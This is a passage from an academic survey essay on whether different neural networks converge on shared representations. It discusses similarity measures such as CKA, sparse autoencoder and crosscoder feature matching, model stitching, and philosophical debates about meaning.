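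Shi and colleagues object mainly to the correction itself. Gröger and colleagues take the best score over all layer pairs, subtract a threshold based on the best shuffled score, and rescale the result so that a perfect score remains 1. Shi and colleagues show that the layers with the highest chance level determine this threshold, and those need not be the layers that are most alike. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20 because one of its layers has a very high effective dimension. The correction gives the small model 0.22 and the larger one 0.19, reversing their order.

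They checked this on four families of language models. For each family, the table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over the vision models. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Family | Sizes | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
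| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge globally is still an open question.

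This is a good argument that the trend's disappearance isn't secure evidence against global convergence, but it doesn't restore the evidence in favour. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering could easily arise by chance. Shi and colleagues also tried correcting each pair of layers before taking the best score, and expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive, but it reversed again, to −0.88.

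The way the activations are prepared is a less conspicuous choice but may matter as much. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values and then scaled every vector to the same length. With both steps, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, measured against the shuffled average. Without the first step, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values were therefore enough to reverse the trend even for neighbour overlap, which was supposed to be the robust finding.

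### Agreement about broad kinds

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. The paper concluded that what the models share is coarse.

Shi and colleagues reproduced the effect with photographs and captions from a standard collection. The typical overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.091 with 256 photographs and 0.0085, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred, with 16,384. Their explanation is that the ten nearest of 256 photographs cover a wide neighbourhood, while the ten nearest of 16,384 are all very close. If the small set has a few pictures of giraffes, both models can pick them out. But if the large set has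 hundreds, each model has to choose the ten most similar, and captions give the language model little information for making that choice.

Both scores are still above chance, the smaller at about 14 times what unrelated models would get and the larger at only about 2.3 times. So the decline doesn't show that the fine detail is unrelated, but anyone quoting a single overlap figure should say how many inputs and neighbours were used.

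Shi and colleagues also compared copies of one small language model, Pythia with 410 million parameters, that differed only in their random starting weights. The overlap between these copies hardly changed as the test set grew. Pairs of different vision models came between these copies and pairs of networks with different kinds of input. Networks with the same design and training therefore seem to share fine detail, while networks with different kinds of input share mainly broad categories.

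Shi and colleagues use results like these to argue that the 2026 disputes are partly about different questions. They arrange the tests by strength. If two models agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on how each input ranks the others and which inputs are its nearest neighbours. Agreement on the order of all distances also implies agreement on spanning trees, but neither neighbours nor trees determine the other. With combinations of the tests included, this arrangement is a lattice, and Shi and colleagues call their general view the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' claim is at the top of the lattice, because their idealised models agree on every distance, but their evidence comes from near the bottom.

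The models differ in which pairs of items they place further apart, and very little of the mismatch arises because one model stretches large distances more than small ones. Shi and colleagues tested this on the 136 pairs of vision and language models. They fitted the best straight line relating the two sets of distances, then allowed any curve that never decreases. The curve explained only about a tenth of one per cent more of the mismatch.

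### Untrained networks are more alike

Comparing language models raises another difficulty, because the models receive the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between two trained models and 0.864 between two untrained models with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435, so the chance effects that inflate CKA probably do not fully explain the difference.

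Usama and Chang take this to mean that training pushes models apart from a similar starting point, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. Transformers share a general design, and even with random weights they tend to produce similar activations for inputs that have similar words in similar places. The choice of problems may also have raised the similarity scores. The problems came from four test collections with quite different formats, so a network whose activations reflect little beyond a problem's wording and length would still group them by collection. As with Laakso and Cottrell's colours, shared groups raise the score whatever else the networks do.

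The comparison shows that a high CKA score between two language models isn't evidence that they learned the same thing, because untrained models score even higher. Trained models may still have learned something in common. Two untrained networks might have similar representations because both reflect the wording of a problem, while two trained ones might have somewhat less similar representations because they reflect its subject. CKA gives one number for each pair, so it can't distinguish these sources of similarity.

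An image and its caption have no wording in common, so there is no obvious reason for two networks with random weights to represent them similarly. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore better evidence of learned similarity than most agreement between language models, although the scores are much lower.

Usama and Chang also looked at where the models agree. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and they took the first layer where it beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that language models take in a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

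The divergence is probably real, but its interpretation is less certain. The layer where success first becomes predictable need not be where any decision is made. Late layers also prepare the next piece of text, and models with different vocabularies must prepare different outputs. The averages also depend a good deal on the choice of layers and problems. Another comparison of the same trained models gave scores between 0.83 and 0.90, well above the overall 0.612.

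Usama and Chang's strangest result was that models were more alike on the problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). This was still true when they added two larger models, LLaMA-3.1 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B. The pattern reversed in mathematics, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, and the difference was negligible for common-sense problems. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which makes their activations similar, but the evidence for this is only a correlation.

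The comparison with untrained networks didn't include the two larger models, both of which date from 2024. Usama and Chang caution that the patterns may change in models with more than 400 billion parameters. The largest language model in Shi and colleagues' vision comparisons has only 30 billion. None of these studies covers current frontier models, whose activations researchers outside the companies usually can't inspect. Convergence could become much clearer at that scale, but so far this is a prediction.

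### From agreement to a shared reality

Suppose the evidence for convergence improved until large models agreed on every distance. Huh and colleagues have an argument that they would then be representing the world. They imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which can be observed as an image, a sentence or something else. They consider a model that learns by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Such a model does best when the similarity of its vectors for two observations *a* and *b* equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

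log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. If red and orange each occur in 10% of scenes and occur together in 4%, their similarity is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4. If blue also occurs in 10% of scenes but occurs with red in 0.5%, the similarity of red and blue is about −0.7. So red ends up nearer to orange than to blue.

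The next step assumes that each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share an image or a sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and the same holds for sentences. The model trained on images and the model trained on sentences must therefore learn the same similarities, which are the similarities between the events.

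Huh and colleagues partly tested their account using colour. They derived similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in small photographs, and compared these with similarities from language models. The two layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Huh and colleagues point out that the assumption about observations is unrealistic, since "a dog on a beach" describes countless photographs, and that their account of what representations converge to is only one candidate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what that is.

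The realist reading is that convergence is a sign of truth. Huh and colleagues relate their view to convergent realism in the philosophy of science, which holds that successive theories get closer to how things are. The best reason to accept the realist reading here is that images and text are very different sources, so if models trained on each still develop similar representations, the simplest explanation is that both sources come from the same world. Huh and colleagues also suggest that larger models should produce fewer false statements, provided that their training data is varied and complete enough.

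Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the sources are independent, and these are not fully independent. The people who wrote the captions were looking at the world, and often at the same pictures. Developers train on overlapping text and favour similar designs, and Huh and colleagues mention that researchers' preference for humanlike systems may itself produce convergence. Models can also agree on something false. In Williams's case of the Polish capital, every model that learned from the outdated text would still place Warsaw in a capital's position. Usama and Chang also warn that convergence may reflect shared mistakes.

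On a weaker reading, which avoids these problems, models trained on related data tend to learn the same patterns of what goes with what, and some of these patterns also hold in the world. This is enough to explain why a language model's arrangement of colours resembles ours. It would also make one model's internal states a useful guide to another's, though it leaves open what any of those states represents.

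Huh and colleagues' mathematics doesn't settle what the models represent. They remark that an event in their argument can be a state of the world or a label for observations "with no further physical meaning", and the similarities are the same either way. The similarities would also be the same for rabbits and for Calvo Garzon's 99% parts of rabbits, so two models could match perfectly without there being any fact about whether they represent rabbits or those parts.

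Churchland identifies content with the pattern, so for him matching patterns would be enough for the two models to share content. A causal theorist would say that the models differ however well they match, because light from rabbits produced the photographs that trained one, and people's use of the word "rabbit" produced the sentences that trained the other. On that view, a perfect score would show that the two causes produce the same pattern, but it would leave open whether being caused by talk about rabbits is enough to represent rabbits.

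## Do different networks learn the same individual features?

A single similarity score for two whole spaces can miss particular contents that both networks represent. Two models might arrange most things differently and still both represent whether a text is about dogs. Fodor and Lepore also asked about something narrower than overall similarity, namely when a dimension of one space stands for the same property as a dimension of another. Researchers now have tools to list candidate dimensions inside a trained network and check whether another network has them too.

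### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as that a text mentions salt. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and activations further along that direction represent the property as more strongly present. The direction can combine the activations of many units, so a feature is a semantic dimension that need not match any neural dimension, meaning the activation of a single unit.

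Single units rarely correspond to single features because networks seem to encode more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer with two units has to encode dogs, salt and law. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a text involves only one of the three topics, the activations show which one. But all three topics change the first unit's activation, so that unit doesn't correspond to any single feature.

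Suppose a second network encodes the same features in directions rotated by 45 degrees. Its first unit has the values 0.71, −0.97 and 0.26 for dogs, salt and law, and its second unit has 0.71, 0.26 and −0.97. Neither unit responds like either unit of the first network, although both networks encode the same three features with the same angles between them.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a layer's activations *h* and computes a much longer list of feature activations *z*, then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

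*z* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

The tables *W*ₑ and *W*ₔ hold the encoder and decoder weights, *b*ₑ and *b*ₔ are constants, and *σ* sets most entries of *z* to zero. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* while keeping the number of active features small, because otherwise the autoencoder could simply copy its input. An L1 autoencoder limits the active features by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *z*, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest entries.

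Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model describe those texts. In a random sample of features from autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b, the descriptions include "references to salt in various contexts", air conditioning systems and the "namespace" keyword in computer code.

### Matching features between models

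Feature universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features. *Towards Universality* (2024) credits the idea to Olah and colleagues, whose 2020 article proposed explaining networks through their features and the circuits that connect them. If the claim is true, much of what researchers learn about one model will also hold for others.

Earlier work looked for matches between single units. Li and colleagues had done this by 2016, and in 2023 Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons" in separately trained vision models. The blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes these neurons as responding to similar things in each model, such as wheels, text or animal faces. Superposition is a reason to expect such matches to be the exception, and it makes autoencoder features better to compare than single units.

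One approach is to train a separate autoencoder for each model, run the same text through both models, and pair the features whose activations correlate best. *Towards Universality* used autoencoders to compare a transformer with Mamba, a language model of a different design, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared features across language models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of matching finds partners for only a minority of features. The matching also requires both models to split text into the same fragments, or tokens.

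The low match rate could mean that the models encode different properties, or that the two autoencoders have divided up similar activations in different ways. Training two autoencoders on the same model separates these explanations, because any mismatch must then come from the autoencoders.

### One model, many lists of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small model, and autoencoders with about 32,000 features, 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B and autoencoders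 with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another run responded to fragments of words, often foreign words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

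Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar decoder direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The figures depended on the type of autoencoder:

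| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Dictionary size probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger autoencoders. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

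Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they were active. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. So the features that reappear are more often the kind that could matter to a theory of content.

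Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but the region of activation space they covered together did. Suppose a model encodes the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder could cover that plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest directions from the two autoencoders are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature would count as shared even though both found the same plane.

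Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows the mechanism is enough to make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

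They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but the descriptions of its features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a feature, and reappearance across seeds is a more demanding test.

### One list for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, with one list of features for all of them. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature activations *f*. It then rebuilds each model's activations from *f*, using separate decoder directions for each model. For models A and B, the standard version minimises

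‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

Here *x*ᴬ and *x̂*ᴬ are A's actual and reconstructed activations, *d*ᵢᴬ is the direction of feature *i* in A, and *λ* sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Both models share one list of features, so nobody has to match features afterwards. The models can also have different numbers of units.

A feature's relative decoder norm shows how far it belongs to one model:

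*R*ᵢᴬ = ‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

Suppose A has two units and B has three. One feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in A and (0, 0.8, 0.6) in B. Both have length 1, so *R* is 0.5 and the feature is shared. Another has the direction (0, 1.9) in A and (0.1, 0, 0) in B. Their lengths are 1.9 and 0.1, so *R* is 1.9/2.0, or 0.95, and the feature belongs almost entirely to A.

The same method can compare a model with earlier versions of itself. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on three stages in the training of Pythia 1B, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They measured how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form at each stage. A feature for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", mattered most after 1 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had almost no effect at that stage and mattered most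 after 4 billion. A network can therefore have different features from an earlier version of itself, much as a person's concepts change with learning.

### How the training objective affects the answer

A crosscoder is biased towards features that both models share. Suppose it has room for one more feature, and can add either one that reduces the error by 1 in each model or one that reduces model A's error by 1.5 and does nothing for model B. The joint objective favours the shared feature, 2 to 1.5, although the other matters more to A. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) confirmed the bias in an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts. Crosscoders consistently learned the 102 concepts that belonged to only one model later than the shared ones.

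The L1 penalty can have the opposite effect, making shared features look specific to one model. Suppose a feature contributes with strength 1 in A and 0.2 in B, and *λ* is 0.4. For each model, the crosscoder is trained to minimise (*s* − *y*)² + 0.4*y*, where *s* is the feature's true strength and *y* is its strength in the crosscoder. The best *y* is *s* − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative, so the feature ends up with strength 0.8 in A and 0 in B. Its relative decoder norm rises from 0.83 to 1, and it appears to exist only in A even though B has it too.

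The L1 penalty also doesn't favor combining two entries into one. An entry with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs the same penalty as two entries, one for each model, that fire on the same texts. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, therefore used a version that directly limits the number of active entries, so that two entries use up twice as much of the limit as one.

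Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models trained separately from scratch on the same text. One was an ordinary "dense" network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share.

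That doesn't follow, because the two directions belong to different spaces. Two networks can encode the same feature in different directions, as the example of dogs, salt and law shows, and unrelated directions in a space with many axes are usually almost perpendicular. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero even for a feature that both models have. To address this, Chaudhari and colleagues reserved some features as shared and gave them the same direction in both models. Their crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. The shared group is about 82% of the total, but the procedure partly determined that figure.

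### What models of different families share

Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first crosscoder comparison of models with different architectures, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To offset the crosscoder's bias towards shared features, they reserved some features for each model alone. They then strengthened or weakened individual features as the models generated text. One Qwen feature controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature produced assertions of American superiority.

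The standard crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the Qwen feature. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so they still had some connection to Qwen. The modified crosscoder's reserved features are exclusive by design, and researchers choose their number in advance (5% in this comparison). The modified crosscoder can therefore identify particular differences but can't measure what proportion of features two models share.

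Ognev and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested how much of several models a single list of features could describe. They trained SharedSAE on four small language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around the common list. Half the time during training, the models jointly determine which features are active, and the other half, one model determines them alone. Joint selection automatically gives all the models the same active features, but when one model determines them alone, researchers can test whether another would have activated the same ones.

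When features were selected for each model separately, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations on average. This was slightly less than the 83.1% explained by autoencoders dedicated to one model, but much more than the 57.4% explained by an ordinary crosscoder. SharedSAE's feature activations also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate autoencoders whose features were matched after training. Many of the mismatches in earlier work may therefore have come from training the autoencoders separately.

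SharedSAE's training objective rewards agreement between models, which weakens it as evidence that the models already had the same features. The reward can't create information that a model lacks, so the small loss of accuracy is still some evidence that they did. But activations also reflect which words are in the input, and Usama and Chang found untrained language models more alike than trained ones. Running SharedSAE on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from learning. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list of features can be learned for the models they tested.

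*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) calls for similar caution. It converts the activations of four language models into a common space and then trains one autoencoder there. When two models process the same text, about 24 of the 32 features active in each are the same, where chance would give far less than one. This is an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that the autoencoder was not trained on. This shows that feature labels can carry over to a new model, but the conversion had already aligned the models before the autoencoder was applied.

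Related models share even more. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a 1.5-billion-parameter student model and the larger models that taught it, all from the Qwen family. They counted a feature as dominated by the teacher if the teacher accounted for more than half of the feature's total decoder length, after a correction for the number of units. Two teachers with 7 billion parameters each dominated only 42 and 30 features. Learning from the teacher slightly changed how often the student used the features they already shared, but didn't pass on the features the teacher dominated.

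### The case of numbers

Numbers are a good test of universality because the candidate features are known in advance. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used representational similarity analysis to compare the vectors that different language models give to numbers, and found them more alike across models than the vectors for random word pieces. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that parts of the vectors for the integers from 0 to 999 repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They found this pattern in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs and in older word vectors.

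The repetition is weaker evidence of a shared feature than it seems, because it also appears in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a classifier could predict a number's last digit from a weighted sum of the units in its vector. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's vectors and 78 on those of a newer recurrent design. It scored at chance on the vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the LSTM's ten-number cycle was stronger than the transformer's.

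A small example shows how this can happen. Each number below 100 has a tens digit *m* and a last digit *r*, and we can place it on a line at *r* + *Bm*. If *B* is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, well away from those ending in 6 or 8. If *B* is 1, then 29, 38, 47 and 56 all lie at 11, so the last digit can't be determined from the position. In both cases, the average position of numbers with the same last digit rises by 1 from one last digit to the next, so the ten-number cycle is equally strong.

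Whether a network learned a usable last-digit feature depended on its data, design and training method. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to each number's overall frequency, the transformer still had the cycles, but its digit scores fell to chance. The feature is very common under favourable conditions, and existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters had it almost perfectly. This is a real case of different networks learning the same feature, but a researcher who looked only at the cycles would have wrongly concluded that the LSTM had learned it too.

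### Are these the dimensions Fodor and Lepore asked for?

Shared features answer part of Fodor and Lepore's 1992 argument. They complained that a theorist has no principled way to choose the axes of a semantic space. An autoencoder finds its axes in the network's own activity, although a researcher still decides how many there are and how sparse. A crosscoder also provides a working test of whether a dimension of one network is the same as a dimension of another. The two dimensions count as the same if both networks' activations move along the feature's directions on the same texts.

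This test, however, equates having the same meaning with responding to the same inputs. Fodor and Lepore considered a similar causal account for the axes and asked why it should cover only them. The question is more pressing for autoencoder features, which are often as specific as ordinary concepts. The test also can't separate rabbits from Calvo Garzon's 99% parts of rabbits, since features for the two would fire on exactly the same texts.

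Model-specific features present a version of the Nebraska case. If one model has an axis that the other lacks, a crosscoder can identify it, but this doesn't show whether the missing axis makes the models' concepts of China different, so the problem of collateral information remains.

### Grindrod's challenge to holism

Grindrod and colleagues hold that language models support a holistic picture of meaning, on which a word means what it does because of its neighbours in the space. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether autoencoder features undermine that picture. The features could instead support what he calls the feature composition view. On this view, "king" means what it does because its vector combines features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, not because it lies near "queen" and "prince". In a sentence about a toy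 lion, the model might remove *ferocious* from the vector for "lion" and add *cuddly*.

One argument for this view is that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so the features must be its parts. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, some columns would be duplicates, and you could combine them to rebuild many words. But you would have learned nothing about what the words mean. Similarly, rebuilding an activation from features doesn't show that the features are parts of a meaning.

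Grindrod also discusses Fodor's "residuum problem". If the meaning of "red" includes *colour*, something should be left when we take *colour* away, but whatever picks out red and nothing else already picks out a colour. Features that come in degrees make this worse, because it is hard to say what half the usual amount of *royal* would mean. He leaves the problem open.

His main evidence is the features themselves. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, an early autoencoder gives four noticeable features: forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that come before "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. They describe the word's role in the sentence quite well. But the first accounts for most of the word's meaning, so the autoencoder has broken little of that meaning down into simpler parts.

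Larger autoencoders learn features that are further from basic meanings. A small one might have features for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, while a larger one might have *red circle*, *blue square* and so on, because one active feature is sparser than two. Sparsity can also turn a feature for *women's names* into one for *women's names other than Lily* once "Lily" has its own feature. Grindrod mentions autoencoders with up to 34 million features, many more than there are words.

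Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items on a par with words, rather than components of word meanings. Holists can therefore add them to their network, in which words and features are nodes linked by similarity of meaning. His one condition is that features must be countable. Directions in space are continuous, so there is always another direction between any two, and a network can't have a node for each. He replies that meaning doesn't seem to be continuous in this way, since we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

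The seed results count against the feature composition view. If words were built from basic meanings, and autoencoders found them, separate runs on the same model should find nearly the same features. A defender could count only the stable features as basic, which carry most of what the model uses. But the share of stable features in GPT-2 ranged from 50% to 81% depending on the autoencoder's type and settings, so the choice of autoencoder would partly determine which meanings were basic. Even a feature that appears in every run can be a compound like *red circle*.

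These results also count against Grindrod's reply. He doesn't discuss the effect of seeds. He also sets aside an earlier argument by Leask and colleagues that no list of features is privileged, on the grounds that it rests on only two autoencoders. The evidence is now much broader. Each run produces a countable list, but Paulo and Belrose's ninth list still added new features. If some of these are alternative directions within one plane, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest, then part of the space has the continuity that Grindrod wanted to rule out, and his network would have no definite set of nodes there.

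The damage to his view is limited, because the stable features fit his picture and he needs only part of the space to be discrete. He could also treat a whole plane, such as the one for days of the week, as a single node. Comparing two models is harder for him. He and his colleagues could compare a word's neighbours in two spaces because both used the same spellings, but features have no spelling. To tell whether "dog" has the same neighbours in two models, someone first has to match the features of one to the features of the other, and the methods for doing that depend on which inputs activate each feature.

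## Can one network use another's representations?

Similarity scores don't measure what a network does with its activations. If a state's content depends partly on what it does in its network, a better way to compare states from networks A and B is to put A's state into B and see whether B's later layers process it as they process B's own states.

Putting A's activations into B also avoids Fodor and Lepore's objection to comparing patterns by their effects, which was that somebody would have to say when an effect in one creature is the same as an effect in another. Both effects now occur in B, so we only need to compare B's outputs. But B can't use A's activations directly, because the two networks have different units and often different numbers of them. We have to translate the activations first, and the value of the test depends on how much the translation adds to what they already contained.

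### Joining the halves of two networks

Stitching uses a simple learned map to translate. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it for image networks in 2015. The procedure is:

1. Choose a layer in each network. Keep A's layers up to that point and B's layers after it.
2. Freeze the weights of both halves.
3. Insert a map that turns A's activations *h* into *hP* + *b*, where *P* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants.
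4. Train only *P* and *b*.
5. Run the hybrid on new inputs and compare its performance with B's.

The map has to be simple because a flexible one could solve the task by itself. An affine map like this one can still undo any stretching. If *P* multiplies the first unit of the original four-colour network by 10, the hybrid behaves exactly like the stretched network. The two networks therefore count as interchangeable under stitching, but not under Churchland's 1998 criterion. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to derive an upper limit on the error after stitching. A high score therefore means that stitching should work, though it can also work without one.

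In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched smaller language models to larger ones from the same family. They ran the same text through both models and trained one map to reproduce the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and another to do the reverse. A penalty encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

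| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All the hybrids work to some extent, with losses below the 10.8 that would come from guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. GPT-2 small into medium works best, with the later half of the medium model using the small model's states about as well as the small model does. The Gemma hybrid that ends in the larger model is much weaker. Its loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which is like choosing among 27 equally likely tokens instead of 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes trained on the same data share features, and that the worse model, usually the smaller one, limits the hybrid.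 But no hybrid does better than the small model alone, and most do clearly worse, so the sharing is partial even within a family.

Chen and colleagues also mapped the small model's activations into the large model's space and back, which raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the round trip doesn't use the large model's layers, and a larger space can hold a smaller one whatever either of them represents.

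### Probes, steering directions and descriptions

The same maps can transfer probes and steering vectors from one model to another. A probe is a weighted sum of activations that detects a property, such as whether a review is positive. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues point out that they have to change differently when the space changes.

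The stretched network shows why. Moving from red to orange means adding (1, 0) in the original network and (10, 0) in the stretched one. A probe that detects orange by reading the first unit has the weights (1, 0) in the original, but it needs (0.1, 0) in the stretched network to give the same output. Multiplying the probe's weights by 10, as with the steering vector, would give 100 for orange instead of 1. Transferring a probe therefore shows that the second model's activations contain the information, while transferring a steering vector shows that the second model's later layers respond to it.

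Chen and colleagues correctly mapped probes and steering vectors differently. To use a small model's probe on a larger model, they mapped the larger model's activations into the small model's space and applied the probe there. They mapped steering vectors from the small model's space into the larger model's. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe from Pythia 70M did about as well on Pythia 160M's activations as one trained on Pythia 160M itself. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Vectors that make Gemma-2 2B answer in another European language worked well in Gemma-2 9B for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

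Sparse autoencoders transferred less well. When Chen and colleagues transferred one from Gemma-2 2B to 9B without further training, it left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. In the Pythia pair, starting training from a transferred autoencoder still saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy.

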